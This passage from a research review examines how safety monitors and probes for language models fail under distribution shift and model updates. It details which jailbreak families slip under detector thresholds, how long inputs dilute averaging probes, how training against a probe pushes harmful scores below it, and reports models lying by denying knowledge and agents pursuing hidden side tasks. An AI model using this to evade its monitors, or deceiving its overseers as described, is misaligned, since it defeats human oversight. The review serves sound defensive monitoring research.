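| Nothing | 75% | 1% | 0.983 | 75% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 37% | 0.04% | 0.983 | 75% |
| Harmful mean falls from 3 to 2 | 37% | 1% | 0.921 | 37% |
| Standard deviation of harmless scores rises to 1.5 | 75% | 6% | 0.952 | 31% |
| Harm becomes ten times as common | 75% | 1% | 0.983 | 75% |
| Security questions grow to a tenth of prompts | 75% | 4.6% | 0.961 | 38% |

Comparing the old inputs with the new ones can reveal covariate shift without labels, but detecting concept shift generally requires them. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that labelled old data and unlabelled new data can't guarantee correct probabilities on the new data without an assumption about how the labels depend on the inputs.

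### Where real drops in performance came from

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, worked out how to divide a drop in performance between changes in *X* and changes in *Y*|*X*. The difficulty is that the old and new relationships can only be compared on inputs that occur in both populations. They therefore train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and give the most weight to the cases it finds hard to place. This produces a shared population, *S*. If *P* is the old population, *Q* the new one, and *R* the average loss for a given input, the total change in loss is

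(E_S[*R*_P] − E_P[*R*_P]) + E_S[*R*_Q − *R*_P] + (E_Q[*R*_Q] − E_S[*R*_Q]).

The middle term is the loss due to a changed relationship. The first and last terms are due to changed inputs, the first to hard cases becoming more frequent and the last to unfamiliar cases. The split depends on the steps chosen, as it does in Hendry's derivation of forecast errors.

In one test, they trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who had a job, and deliberately left out education. The model was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in *Y*|*X*. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. An economist would call education an omitted variable whose mean differs between the two states, which is the kind of omission that causes forecast failure.

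When the problem was in the inputs, the remedy was different. A model trained on data that over-represented people aged 25 or under reached 69% accuracy on the general population, and reweighting the same data raised this to 80%. If the training data contained nobody older than 25, reweighting could not help, because there were no older people to give more weight to. In that case, using a model trained on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

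Cai and colleagues also examined a satellite-image classifier trained to produce similar internal features for old and new images. This training reduced the loss from shifted features but increased the loss from a changed relationship between features and labels, so the classifier did no better than an ordinary one. Making activations look the same before and after a change may therefore fail to protect a probe.

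*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined whether changes in *X* or in *Y*|*X* usually cause performance to drop in five tabular datasets, where each case is a row of recorded facts. Of 169 pairs of training and target populations with a marked drop, about 80% were affected mainly by changes in *Y*|*X*. This may not hold for text. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the pattern in tables to missing variables, and notes that changes in *X* are more common in image data because people label the same picture consistently. A prompt is more like a picture in this respect. But a monitor that reduces the prompt to a single score discards most of the prompt's information, and so creates missing variables.

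Later work found that some subgroups lose much more accuracy than the average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model of health-insurance coverage lost 13.7% of accuracy on average when the researchers moved it from Nebraska to Louisiana, but 19.4% in a subgroup that made up half of the new data. A model that predicted hospital readmissions lost 6.1% on average and 15.4% in one large subgroup when they moved it to another hospital. Both transfers involved changes in *X* and in *Y*|*X*. Part of the loss at the second hospital arose because the two hospitals extracted the number of emergency visits differently. Once the researchers corrected this, the loss due to changed inputs was no longer statistically significant.

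*Validation is not enough*, which followed clinical AI systems after deployment, reports a similar fault. Worsening calibration was associated more consistently with missing inputs and delayed data than with changes in the patient population. These associations don't establish the cause, but they suggest checking the data pipeline before attributing the problem to a real change in patients.

The size of a visible shift may help to estimate the size of an invisible one. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 replications of social-science experiments at 65 sites. Differences in the participants' recorded traits did not fully explain the differences in results. On a standardised scale, however, the unexplained shift was often smaller than the visible one, so the visible shift gave a rough upper limit. The paper restricts this finding to settings without adversarial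 patterns, so it does not cover a monitor under attack. The choice of remedy also depends on the kind of shift. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) explains this for language models that play the part of consumers. Reweighting can correct a panel with too many young city dwellers, but not one whose simulated city dwellers are too eager to buy.

None of these studies separates threshold failure from ranking failure. Credit and medical researchers come closer. Banks often track the KS statistic, the largest gap between a model's detection rate and its false-positive rate across all thresholds. In the invented example, it stays at 0.87 when all scores fall together but drops to 0.68 when only the scores of harmful cases fall. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes checking whether a fall in KS comes from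 sampling noise, a changed mix of products or changed applicants, and suspecting the model only if part of the fall remains unexplained. So far, only simulations support this procedure.

Medical researchers often regress actual outcomes on the log-odds that the old model predicts. A slope of 1 with a non-zero constant means that only the level has drifted. In the invented example, the slope stays at 1 when all scores fall together but drops to two-thirds when only the harmful ones do. (A low slope isn't proof of ranking failure, since merely doubling every score would also halve it.)

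Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, applied this test to 25,344 admissions to Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020. The association with death changed over time for 22 of the 48 patient characteristics they examined. A model fitted on the earlier years still ranked later patients well but overestimated their risk of death, a pattern they call "level rather than structural drift". Of these studies, this one most closely matches the economists' account, in which many slopes change but the error comes from the mean. It covers only one region and one outcome, and it does not involve people trying to fool the model.

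Other shifts affect the calibration slope as well as the level. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* simulated simultaneous changes in the patients, the frequency of the outcome and the effect of a predictor. Correcting only the constant left the slope at about 0.75, while refitting the slope as well brought it to 0.95 or higher.

### The sources of error, translated

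The table pairs the main sources of forecast error with their nearest counterparts in a monitor. The pairings are inferences from the algebra, because the econometric work deals with economic series, not classifiers.

| Source of forecast error | Effect on a forecast | Counterpart in a monitor | Effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location shift | Lasting bias | All scores move together, or harm becomes more or less common | Threshold failure if scores move; wrong probabilities in both cases |
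| Slope change | Extra variance, plus bias if the predictors have non-zero means | The separating direction rotates, or only the harmful scores move | Ranking failure, plus threshold failure if a rotation also moves the harmless mean |
| Mis-specified deterministic terms | Bias that past data already contained | A threshold set on unrepresentative harmless prompts | Wrong error rates from the first day of use |
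| Mis-specified dynamics | Extra variance, already present in past data | A formula too simple for the task, such as an average that ignores the order of tokens | Weak ranking in testing and in use alike |
| Measurement error at the forecast origin | Bias in that forecast | Missing text, or activations computed differently from those used in training | Resembles a common shift if it affects all cases equally |
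| Estimation error | Usually a little extra variance | Too few examples; with 1,000 harmless prompts, a nominal 1% false-positive rate may really be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7% | Imprecise weights and threshold |
| Omitted variable | Extra variance, plus bias if its mean shifts | Something the score doesn't reveal, such as the topic | Little new harm until the mix of cases changes |
| Unpredictable shock | Variance that no model removes | Prompts whose purpose their text doesn't reveal | Overlap between the classes that no monitor removes |
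| Change in the variance of shocks | Larger errors without bias | Harmless scores spread out | More false positives and worse ranking |

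## When the incoming traffic changes, does a monitor's threshold fail or its ranking?

A monitor's incoming traffic changes when new users arrive, topics shift or inputs get longer. Recent tests show that both the threshold and the ranking can fail. The new harmless inputs often score higher than the old ones, so the old threshold raises far too many false alarms. Resetting the threshold fixes the false alarms, but often reveals that the monitor misses whole classes of attack. Researchers need both the AUC on the new traffic and the error rates at the old threshold to tell the two failures apart, but many studies report only one.

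### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues report failures of both the threshold and the ranking. They ran four detectors on four open models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. All four detectors use the model's internals. One is a linear probe. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients (the adjustments that training on it would make to the model) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures signs of refusal in the hidden states. MTK ranks 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious, by their closeness to the new prompt at each layer, and flags unusual patterns.

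They first set each threshold to allow 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, MTK's false-positive rate was 11.6% for Llama-3, 23.6% for Llama-2, 25.2% for Vicuna and 27.2% for Mistral. The linear probe's rate ranged from 12.4% to 19.8%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* counts a probe as damaged by a model update if its false-positive rate at least doubles. By that standard, MTK was damaged on all four models, although only the prompts had changed.

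Chance can't explain most of these increases. With only 200 calibration prompts, a threshold set at 5% could by chance give a rate of up to about 9%, and most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. A threshold set on equally few ToxicChat prompts also did better than the Dolly one, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. For MTK and the linear probe, Dolly had also supplied some of the harmless examples used to build the detector, and new Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. Setting these detectors' thresholds on Dolly is a little like judging a forecasting model by its fit to past data. But GradSafe, which had no such overlap, also exceeded 5% on every model.

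Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on others. MTK's false-positive rate returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its detection rate, averaged over the twelve families, fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The linear probe's detection rate fell on every model, and fell most on Vicuna, from 76.5% to 40.3%. The old thresholds had caught many attacks only because they were low enough to also flag a large share of ordinary prompts.

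Both tests used the same attacks, so the location shift affected only the harmless scores. They rose towards the harmful ones, which weakens the ranking as well.

By a rough calculation, such a shift could explain only part of the lost detection. Suppose that harmless and harmful scores were normally distributed with equal spread. On Llama-2, a false-positive rate of 23.6% instead of 5% would then mean that harmless scores had risen by 0.93 standard deviations, and resetting the threshold to restore the 5% rate would have cut detection from 96.5% to about 81%. Detection actually fell to 57%, and much of the difference comes from families that MTK hardly detected.

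### How a high AUC can hide missed attacks

The table shows MTK's results for some of these families after the reset, with one success for comparison. The last column gives the value the AUC would imply if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, as in the earlier invented example.

| Class of attack | Model | AUC | Detection rate | Detection implied by the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
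| Suffix | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% | 72% |
| Suffix | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% | 63% |
| Multilingual | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Template | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% | 65% |
| Decomposition | Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% | 66% |
| Suffix | Mistral | 0.981 | 100% | 90% |

Detection can be this low if a family's scores are bunched just below the threshold. Suppose every attack in a family gets the same score and 6% of harmless prompts score higher. Each attack then outranks the other 94%, so the AUC is 0.94. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts is just above the attacks' score, so it catches none of them, while one that flags 7% catches them all. A monitor that detects nothing can have an AUC as high as 0.95 at a 5% false-positive rate, or 0.99 at a 1% rate.

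The suffix family on Llama-2 comes close to this extreme. Its detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. On Llama-3, about 8% of harmless prompts scored higher than the average suffix attack, so catching most of these attacks would probably require a false-positive rate of 8% or more.

Tehabsim and colleagues call these operating-point failures and distinguish them from ranking failures. In one ranking failure, the linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUC of 0.586 for the suffix family, not much better than chance. HiddenDetect did worse on the same model, with an AUC of 0.090, which means it usually scored the attacks lower than harmless prompts.

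An operating-point failure is a ranking problem confined to the highest-scoring harmless prompts, which carry little weight in the AUC. It is not quite a threshold failure, because the threshold already gives the intended false-positive rate. The operator can catch the missed attacks only by accepting more false alarms, which might mean a few more on Llama-2 and many more elsewhere.

The problem appeared in eleven of the sixteen combinations of detector and model, each of which had at least one sizeable family with an AUC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%. At a 1% false positive rate, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although the average AUC reached 0.962. The attackers did not try to adapt to the detectors, so these figures may overstate the detectors' performance.

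### Why the detectors missed some families

Part of the reason is the set of examples that define harm for the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with examples from the suffix family, then reset the threshold. Detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100% on Llama-3 and from 1.1% to 100% on Vicuna. Swapping in other ordinary malicious prompts instead made almost no difference. So the models' internal states contained a usable signal that the detector missed with its original references.

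Along with this gain, average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7% on Llama-3 and from 47.2% to 9.5% on Mistral. On Mistral, detection of the suffix family itself also got worse.

Even an arbitrary choice of references can affect detection. When the researchers randomly redrew only MTK's references for Mistral, detection of the suffix family ranged from 0% to 100%, although MTK's average AUC had changed little across full reruns with different random seeds. The variation between draws wasn't always larger than the uncertainty from sampling the prompts, so references may not be the main source of instability. But a developer who tests one draw and reports the AUC would not notice that detection varies between draws.

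### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved linear probes from one language model to another. They matched the two models' activations on 600 neutral sentences and rotated the probes accordingly. They set the threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a dataset about prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), then applied it to the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set for false alarms. The transferred probes flagged 31% of these safe prompts. Probes trained directly on the target model flagged 27%, so most of the excess over 5% came from the change of prompts rather than the change of model.

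When they set the threshold on half of the XSTest safe prompts and tested it on the other half, the false-positive rate returned to about 5%. As they point out, this happens with any score, even a useless one, as long as the two halves come from the same population. A restored false-positive rate is therefore no evidence that a monitor has recovered. The detection rate at the new threshold is better evidence, and it varied widely. Transferred probes that used the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations caught 81% of unsafe prompts, close to the 86% caught by probes built directly on the target model. Transferred logistic-regression probes caught only 51%, although their AUC was still about 0.9.

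*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used harmless prompts that were harder to tell from harmful ones. Schwarz wrote rules for matched pairs of a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. For five models, probes trained on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests had AUCs of at least 0.996 on that kind of data, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 matched pairs. On the pairs, the old thresholds still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

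Here the threshold and the ranking both failed. The middle 80% of scores for the legitimate requests lay entirely above the same range for XSTest's safe prompts, which is direct evidence of a shift in level. Setting new thresholds on the matched pairs lowered the average of the two error rates to between 23% and 33%. This removed between a third and a half of the error at the old thresholds, and the rest came from poor ranking.

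The cause may be that the score partly measures topic. Within a pair, where both requests share a topic, the harmful request outscored its legitimate partner 83% to 93% of the time. The AUC for the whole set, which also compares requests on different topics, would suggest a lower rate. In economists' terms, topic behaves like an omitted variable whose mean has shifted. New probes trained on the matched pairs reached AUCs of at least 0.98 on the three models tested, so the activations did contain the information needed to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones.

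Some cases look much more like pure threshold failures. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) applied ready-made safety classifiers to a task outside their training, checking cases against written regulations. Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.908 but an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of only 0.158. Resetting its threshold with ten labelled pairs raised the F1 score to 0.804. The same reset raised Llama Guard 3's F1 score from 0.265 to just 0.580, because its weak ranking (an AUC of 0.749) limited what a new threshold could do.

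Sadhu and colleagues' own probe ranked inputs less accurately on data unlike its training data, where its average AUC fell from 0.849 to 0.728. They also conclude that the probe's direction transfers to new kinds of data while its threshold does not, citing false-positive rates of 77% to 94%, but this overstates how well the direction transfers. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.728 gives about 78% false positives at 95% detection, even when the threshold is reset for the new data.

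*SpecGuard* (2026) supports the claim better. It describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The detector's normal score differed between the four kinds of task, but in all four, inputs with a trigger still scored well outside the normal range on average. On the hardest task, summarising news, normal scores were also more spread out, and the AUC was 0.874. A change of traffic can therefore alter the spread of normal scores as well as their level, and a single false-positive rate doesn't show which has changed.

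A threshold can fail even after an operator has raised it as a precaution. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail based on text similarity. Its threshold gave no false alarms on 192 calibration cases for either of two models, but on new legitimate tasks it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, the stricter threshold also cut detection from 11 of 19 harmful cases to one. These figures don't include an AUC, so we can't tell from them how much a better threshold would help.

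### Deception probes

Researchers often test deception probes on kinds of lie that were missing from the training data. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that language models produced themselves. In one of its datasets, Llama-3.3-70B denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although other tests show that it knows them. A linear probe on the middle layer usually ranked these lies above honest answers (AUC 0.936), but caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. It also flagged almost none of the honest answers, so nearly every score must have been below the threshold, as happens when all scores fall together. The ranking itself failed for a probe built the same way at an earlier layer, which had an AUC of 0.109 on the same lies.

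The AUC of 0.936 may overstate how well the probe detects lies. Almost all the lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, and checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916. Among replies with identical wording, the probe's AUC was 0.779.

Resetting thresholds helped only modestly across five of the benchmark's datasets. With the ordinary-instruction threshold, the same probe caught 28% of lies on average and flagged 3% of honest answers. Giving each dataset its own threshold, set to flag 1% of its honest answers, raised detection to 32%. Al Zami and colleagues built a second detector from activations during honest and deceptive role-play. Resetting its thresholds in the same way raised detection from 41% to 47% and lowered false positives from 3% to 1%. Both error rates can improve when scores have moved up in some datasets and down in others. A third detector, designed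 to measure whether the model knows an answer, flagged 23% of honest answers at the original threshold. Resetting its thresholds to flag 1% lowered detection from 34% to 21%.

In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set for 2% false positives, but only 18.9% when it was set for 1%. The steep drop suggests that many deceptive runs scored close to the threshold. The figures don't show whether either threshold would keep its false-positive rate on different traffic.

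Changed inputs don't always make a monitor fail. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a monitor for agents on 762 requests chosen to differ from the earlier ones. The AUC was 0.943 and the detection rate was 71%, compared with 0.935 and 72% on the full test. The false-positive rate was 2.1%, within the 5% limit. Neither the ranking nor the threshold failed on these requests, though detection was still below the 80% that the researchers had required.

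Other studies can reveal only a ranking failure. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 mostly artificial transcripts and tested them on long runs in which an agent secretly pursued a side task. The best AUC was 0.987, so ranking held up despite a large change in input. But they set each threshold using the test's own harmless steps, which fixes the false-positive rate at 1%. They acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) relies mainly on the AUC and leaves thresholds with a strict limit on false positives to future work.

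A reported 1% threshold may also have been set differently from its published description. *Did you lie?* (2026) re-implemented a well-known 2025 deception probe and could match the published results only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens scored above it, but in the published description, it was 1% of whole responses. The two thresholds can differ a good deal because averaging over a response evens out extreme token scores.

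### Longer inputs and production monitors

Google DeepMind's tests for Gemini include the largest change in input length. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on short prompts and applied them to prompts mostly close to a million tokens long. A probe that averages over tokens missed 99.1% of the long attacks and flagged 0.5% of the long harmless prompts. A probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. Averaging dilutes a short harmful request among many harmless tokens, whereas the maximum tends to rise with length because a longer text has more chances to contain a high score.

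Kramár and colleagues report error rates at one threshold and no AUC, which usually isn't enough to tell whether a probe's threshold or its ranking failed. But lowering a threshold can only add detections, so a single pair of error rates sets limits on the AUC. For the averaging probe on long inputs, the AUC could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.995, which rules out almost nothing. The probe that the researchers eventually selected takes the highest average over short windows of text. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, so its AUC must be at least 0.96. Its ranking and threshold both still worked on long prompts, even though it wasn't trained on any.

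Alpman and Altun's probes, trained on short texts, had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.76 on documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden instructions, which is a ranking failure. Probes trained directly on the target model did no better than 0.77, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.84. The researchers did not establish the cause.

Mahato and Ren (2026) found a similar loss in robot control. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, they trained a probe to recognise the moments before a robot fails when something blocks part of its view. The probe's AUC was 0.972 for that disturbance but 0.689 when the camera image shifted instead.

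Anthropic's published tests give less direct evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its text classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a standard test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a harder one. A misplaced threshold could explain those rates. But larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same robustness to attack, which suggests that the smaller ones also ranked them less well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares how many attacks succeed against probes and classifiers when their thresholds are set to refuse 0.1% of real-user conversations. This is a realistic test of protection, but the success rate doesn't show whether the successful attacks scored just below the threshold or far below it.

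### How well the location-shift account fits

If a change in traffic only moved all the scores up or down together, the AUC would not fall, and a new threshold would restore both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Qwen3Guard comes closest to this pattern. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues and by Schwarz, scores rose for harmless prompts but not for attacks. This rise explains much of the excess in false alarms. It also explains some of the lost detection, because the threshold had to rise with the harmless scores.

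The missed attack families need another explanation, because those attacks were the same before and after the traffic changed, and changing MTK's references altered their detection far more than a shift in level would predict. They are closer to the economists' case of a mis-specified model, except that the low threshold from the curated prompts had hidden the weakness. An alarm on the average score of all traffic might detect the rise in harmless scores, but the scores of the missed attacks may not have changed at all.

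## When the monitored model is updated, can the failure of its probes be predicted and repaired?

A developer who updates a language model knows when the break occurs, which economists seldom do. The developer can also run the same prompts through the old and new versions and compare the activations for each prompt. Economists can't make the same comparison for most breaks, since they can't rerun the UK economy of 2008 without the financial crisis. They come closest when a statistics office changes how it measures something, because the office can calculate the old and new series for the same quarters and link them.

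Duan used these advantages to predict which probes an update would damage and repair the damaged ones without new labels. The predictions and repairs both worked fairly well, but Duan judged the damage mainly by the AUC. Other researchers have since found updates that barely change the AUC but move the false-positive rate far from its target.

### Twelve updates and four kinds of probe

Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the unchanged probes on updated versions of each model. Three kinds of probe were meant to detect harmful requests, personal data and high-stakes situations. A fourth was meant to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan calls this fourth kind a refusal probe, though its labels describe the prompt and not the model's response. Duan trained each kind of probe five times at each of six layers.

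Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only small add-on matrices, called adapters, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Six of these came from three adapters, one each for general instruction-following, safe behaviour and the removal of personal data, which Duan tested both as add-ons and merged into the weights. For the seventh, Duan used QLoRA, training a safety adapter on top of a quantized model.

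Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run. All the probes had an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan counted a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a big drop and treated a probe as unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
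| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merged and unmerged adapters damaged almost exactly the same probes, so the way a developer serves an adapter makes little difference. This overlap also means that the 2,520 combinations tested are not all independent evidence, and they came from only eight separately trained adapters, four for each model. When Duan retrained a safety adapter from three random starting points, the median changes in AUC differed by up to 0.024, which is large compared with a typical drop of 0.037.

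Big drops were most common for personal-data probes (57%), followed by probes for harmful requests (36%), high stakes (21%) and refusal (8%). The AUC exaggerates these differences, because a probe that starts with a higher AUC has to lose more of the gap between its two groups of scores before its AUC falls by 0.05. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the refusal probe, which had a median AUC of 0.993 before the update, had to lose 35% of the gap, while the personal-data probe, which started at 0.848, had to lose only 19%. On the same assumption, the median changes in AUC correspond to a loss of about 31% of the gap for personal data, 12% for both harmful requests and high stakes, and 8% for refusal. The personal-data probe was still the most fragile, but it lost about four times as much of its gap as the refusal probe, whereas its big drops were about seven times as common.

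Duan suggests that the model represents personal details along directions in which its activations vary little, and that fine-tuning easily shifts such directions. Some of the adapters were also trained on text containing personal details.

### Predicting the damage

Duan then tried to predict the change in AUC before testing the updated model. This is easier than forecasting a structural break, because the developer knows which update is coming and only has to estimate the harm. The inputs, all available beforehand, included the model, the kind of probe, the layer, the update, the probe's accuracy on the old model, and the geometry of the old activations, such as the distance between the average positive and negative cases. Duan fitted four standard types of predictor, including random forests.

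Much of the damage follows simple patterns, so even a crude rule would predict it well. Duan therefore compared the predictors with eight lookup tables of average changes. One table held the average for each pairing of update and layer, with a coarser average for new cases that had no entry.

Each test held out one update, one kind of probe, one family of updates or one model, and trained on the rest. Duan scored the predictions by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of damage matches the actual order and 0 if the two are unrelated. Duan required in advance that the best predictor beat the best lookup table by at least 0.05 in at least two of these four settings.

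| Held out | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of twelve updates | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One of four kinds of probe | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One of six update families | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One of two models | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

The predictor did not beat the lookup table by the required margin on an unseen model. There were only two models, so it learned from one and predicted for the other. Its correlation was no lower than for an unseen kind of probe, but the lookup table was harder to beat because the two models showed much the same pattern of damage.

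The other margins may be somewhat inflated. Duan compared the best of sixteen combinations of predictor and inputs with the best of only eight tables, and the best of a larger set is more likely to have come out on top by luck. This could matter for the margin of 0.053, which barely passed. Some of the held-out families were also not really new, because LoRA and merged LoRA damaged nearly the same probes, so training on one provided most of the information needed to predict the other.

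With all the inputs, the predictions missed the true change in AUC by 0.024 on average, about half of what counts as a big drop. They are accurate enough to decide which probes to test first but not to replace testing, and Duan recommends using them this way. If a developer could recheck only 30% of the probes, picking them by predicted risk would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives.

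### Why the repair is more than an intercept correction

When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Fine-tuning had therefore left the information in the activations, but the old probe's direction was no longer the right one for reading it.

Training a new probe requires labelled prompts, whereas Duan's repair needs only unlabelled ones. The developer runs them through both versions of the model and fits a matrix *A* that turns each new activation *h*′ into an estimate of the old one. The old probe then scores the estimate. If the map also includes a constant shift *c*, the repaired score is

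*w*·(*Ah*′ + *c*) + *b* = (*A*ᵀ*w*)·*h*′ + (*b* + *w*·*c*).

An intercept correction would change only the last bracket. This shifts all the scores by the same amount, so it can't restore an AUC that has fallen. The map also replaces the weights *w* with *A*ᵀ*w*, which points in a new direction. In economic terms, it re-estimates the slopes as well as the constant. A forecaster can't do this soon after a break because few new outcomes have arrived, but the developer can get a pair of activations from every prompt they run.

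Duan tested the repair on 216 combinations. Of these, 111 needed it, and the map repaired them all. The update had lowered the AUC of the personal-data probes by 0.13 to 0.15, and the map restored it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted on wrongly matched pairs made the probes much worse, as did random rotations used in place of the map.

The count of 111 is less impressive than these recoveries because a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, and in the main test most probes with big drops had stayed above 0.70 without repair. The recovered values are also for the best label-free map, and picking the best map by its AUC would require labels.

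The labels for all four kinds of probe depended on the prompt, so they stayed the same when the model changed. If a probe predicts the model's own behaviour, its labels can change with the model. Alpman and Altun tested probes for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. When they moved logistic-regression probes from one model to another, the AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the target model. For a simpler type of probe, on a subset of the prompts, 98% of the loss arose because the two models behaved differently, and no map between activations can repair that part of the loss.

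### Is the damage a shift or a rotation?

Duan's finding that quantization does little harm applies to ranking, not to thresholds. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tests thresholds, but under other kinds of update. The researchers froze each probe's weights and its threshold, which they had set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests on 16 public updates, and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the probes.

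Scores rose most when Mistral-7B went from a base model, trained only to continue text, to a chat model. The false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15% and the detection rate from 40% to 79%. If the scores were normally distributed, harmless scores rose by about 1.3 standard deviations and harmful ones by about 1.1, which is close to a pure location shift. Scores fell only once, with a later version of the same chat model. This was more dangerous because the detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

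The change in the mean of the harmless scores accounted for the new false-positive rate in only nine of the 22 cases where that rate had moved by a factor of more than 1.5. The changes in mean and spread together accounted for it in 17. Small changes in spread matter when the false-positive rate is low. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a 20% increase in their standard deviation raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 2.6%. This is still a threshold failure if all the scores stretch by the same factor.

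The same researchers also come closest to testing mean-centring alone. They recalculated the mean and standard deviation of each activation on the updated model, which brought the false-positive rate closer to its target. Updating only the means gave 76% of this improvement, with an interval from 64% to 91%. This is an average over seven updates, and for five of them the improvement was too uncertain to work out the share due to the means. Even so, it suggests that most of the threshold failure came from a location shift in the activations.

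How far the activations shifted along the probe's direction mattered more than how far they shifted overall. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B briefly on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. At the layer they examined, safety training moved the average harmless activation less than twice as far as general training did, but more than fifty times as far along the probe's direction. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target after safety training and 1.6 times after general training. Perhaps safety training makes the model represent harmless prompts as more harmful, though the researchers do not claim this is the cause. The damage was greatest after only 25 training steps.

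The shift can also go the other way. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training a model against a frozen probe moved the scores of harmful cases below the probe's boundary, although harmful and harmless cases could still be separated.

Common shifts like these don't explain why the AUC fell in Duan's tests. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on the cause. After a small model was trained for 1,500 more steps, its probes fell almost to chance, and a linear map with a constant restored them. Maps limited to one or four directions recovered almost nothing, and a pure rotation recovered about half of the loss. Nearly full recovery required stretching or skewing the activations in 16 to 64 directions, so a simple shift is an unlikely explanation. But these were tiny models trained on synthetic stories,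 and only one of the three cases was an update. The other two compared models trained separately from different random starting points.

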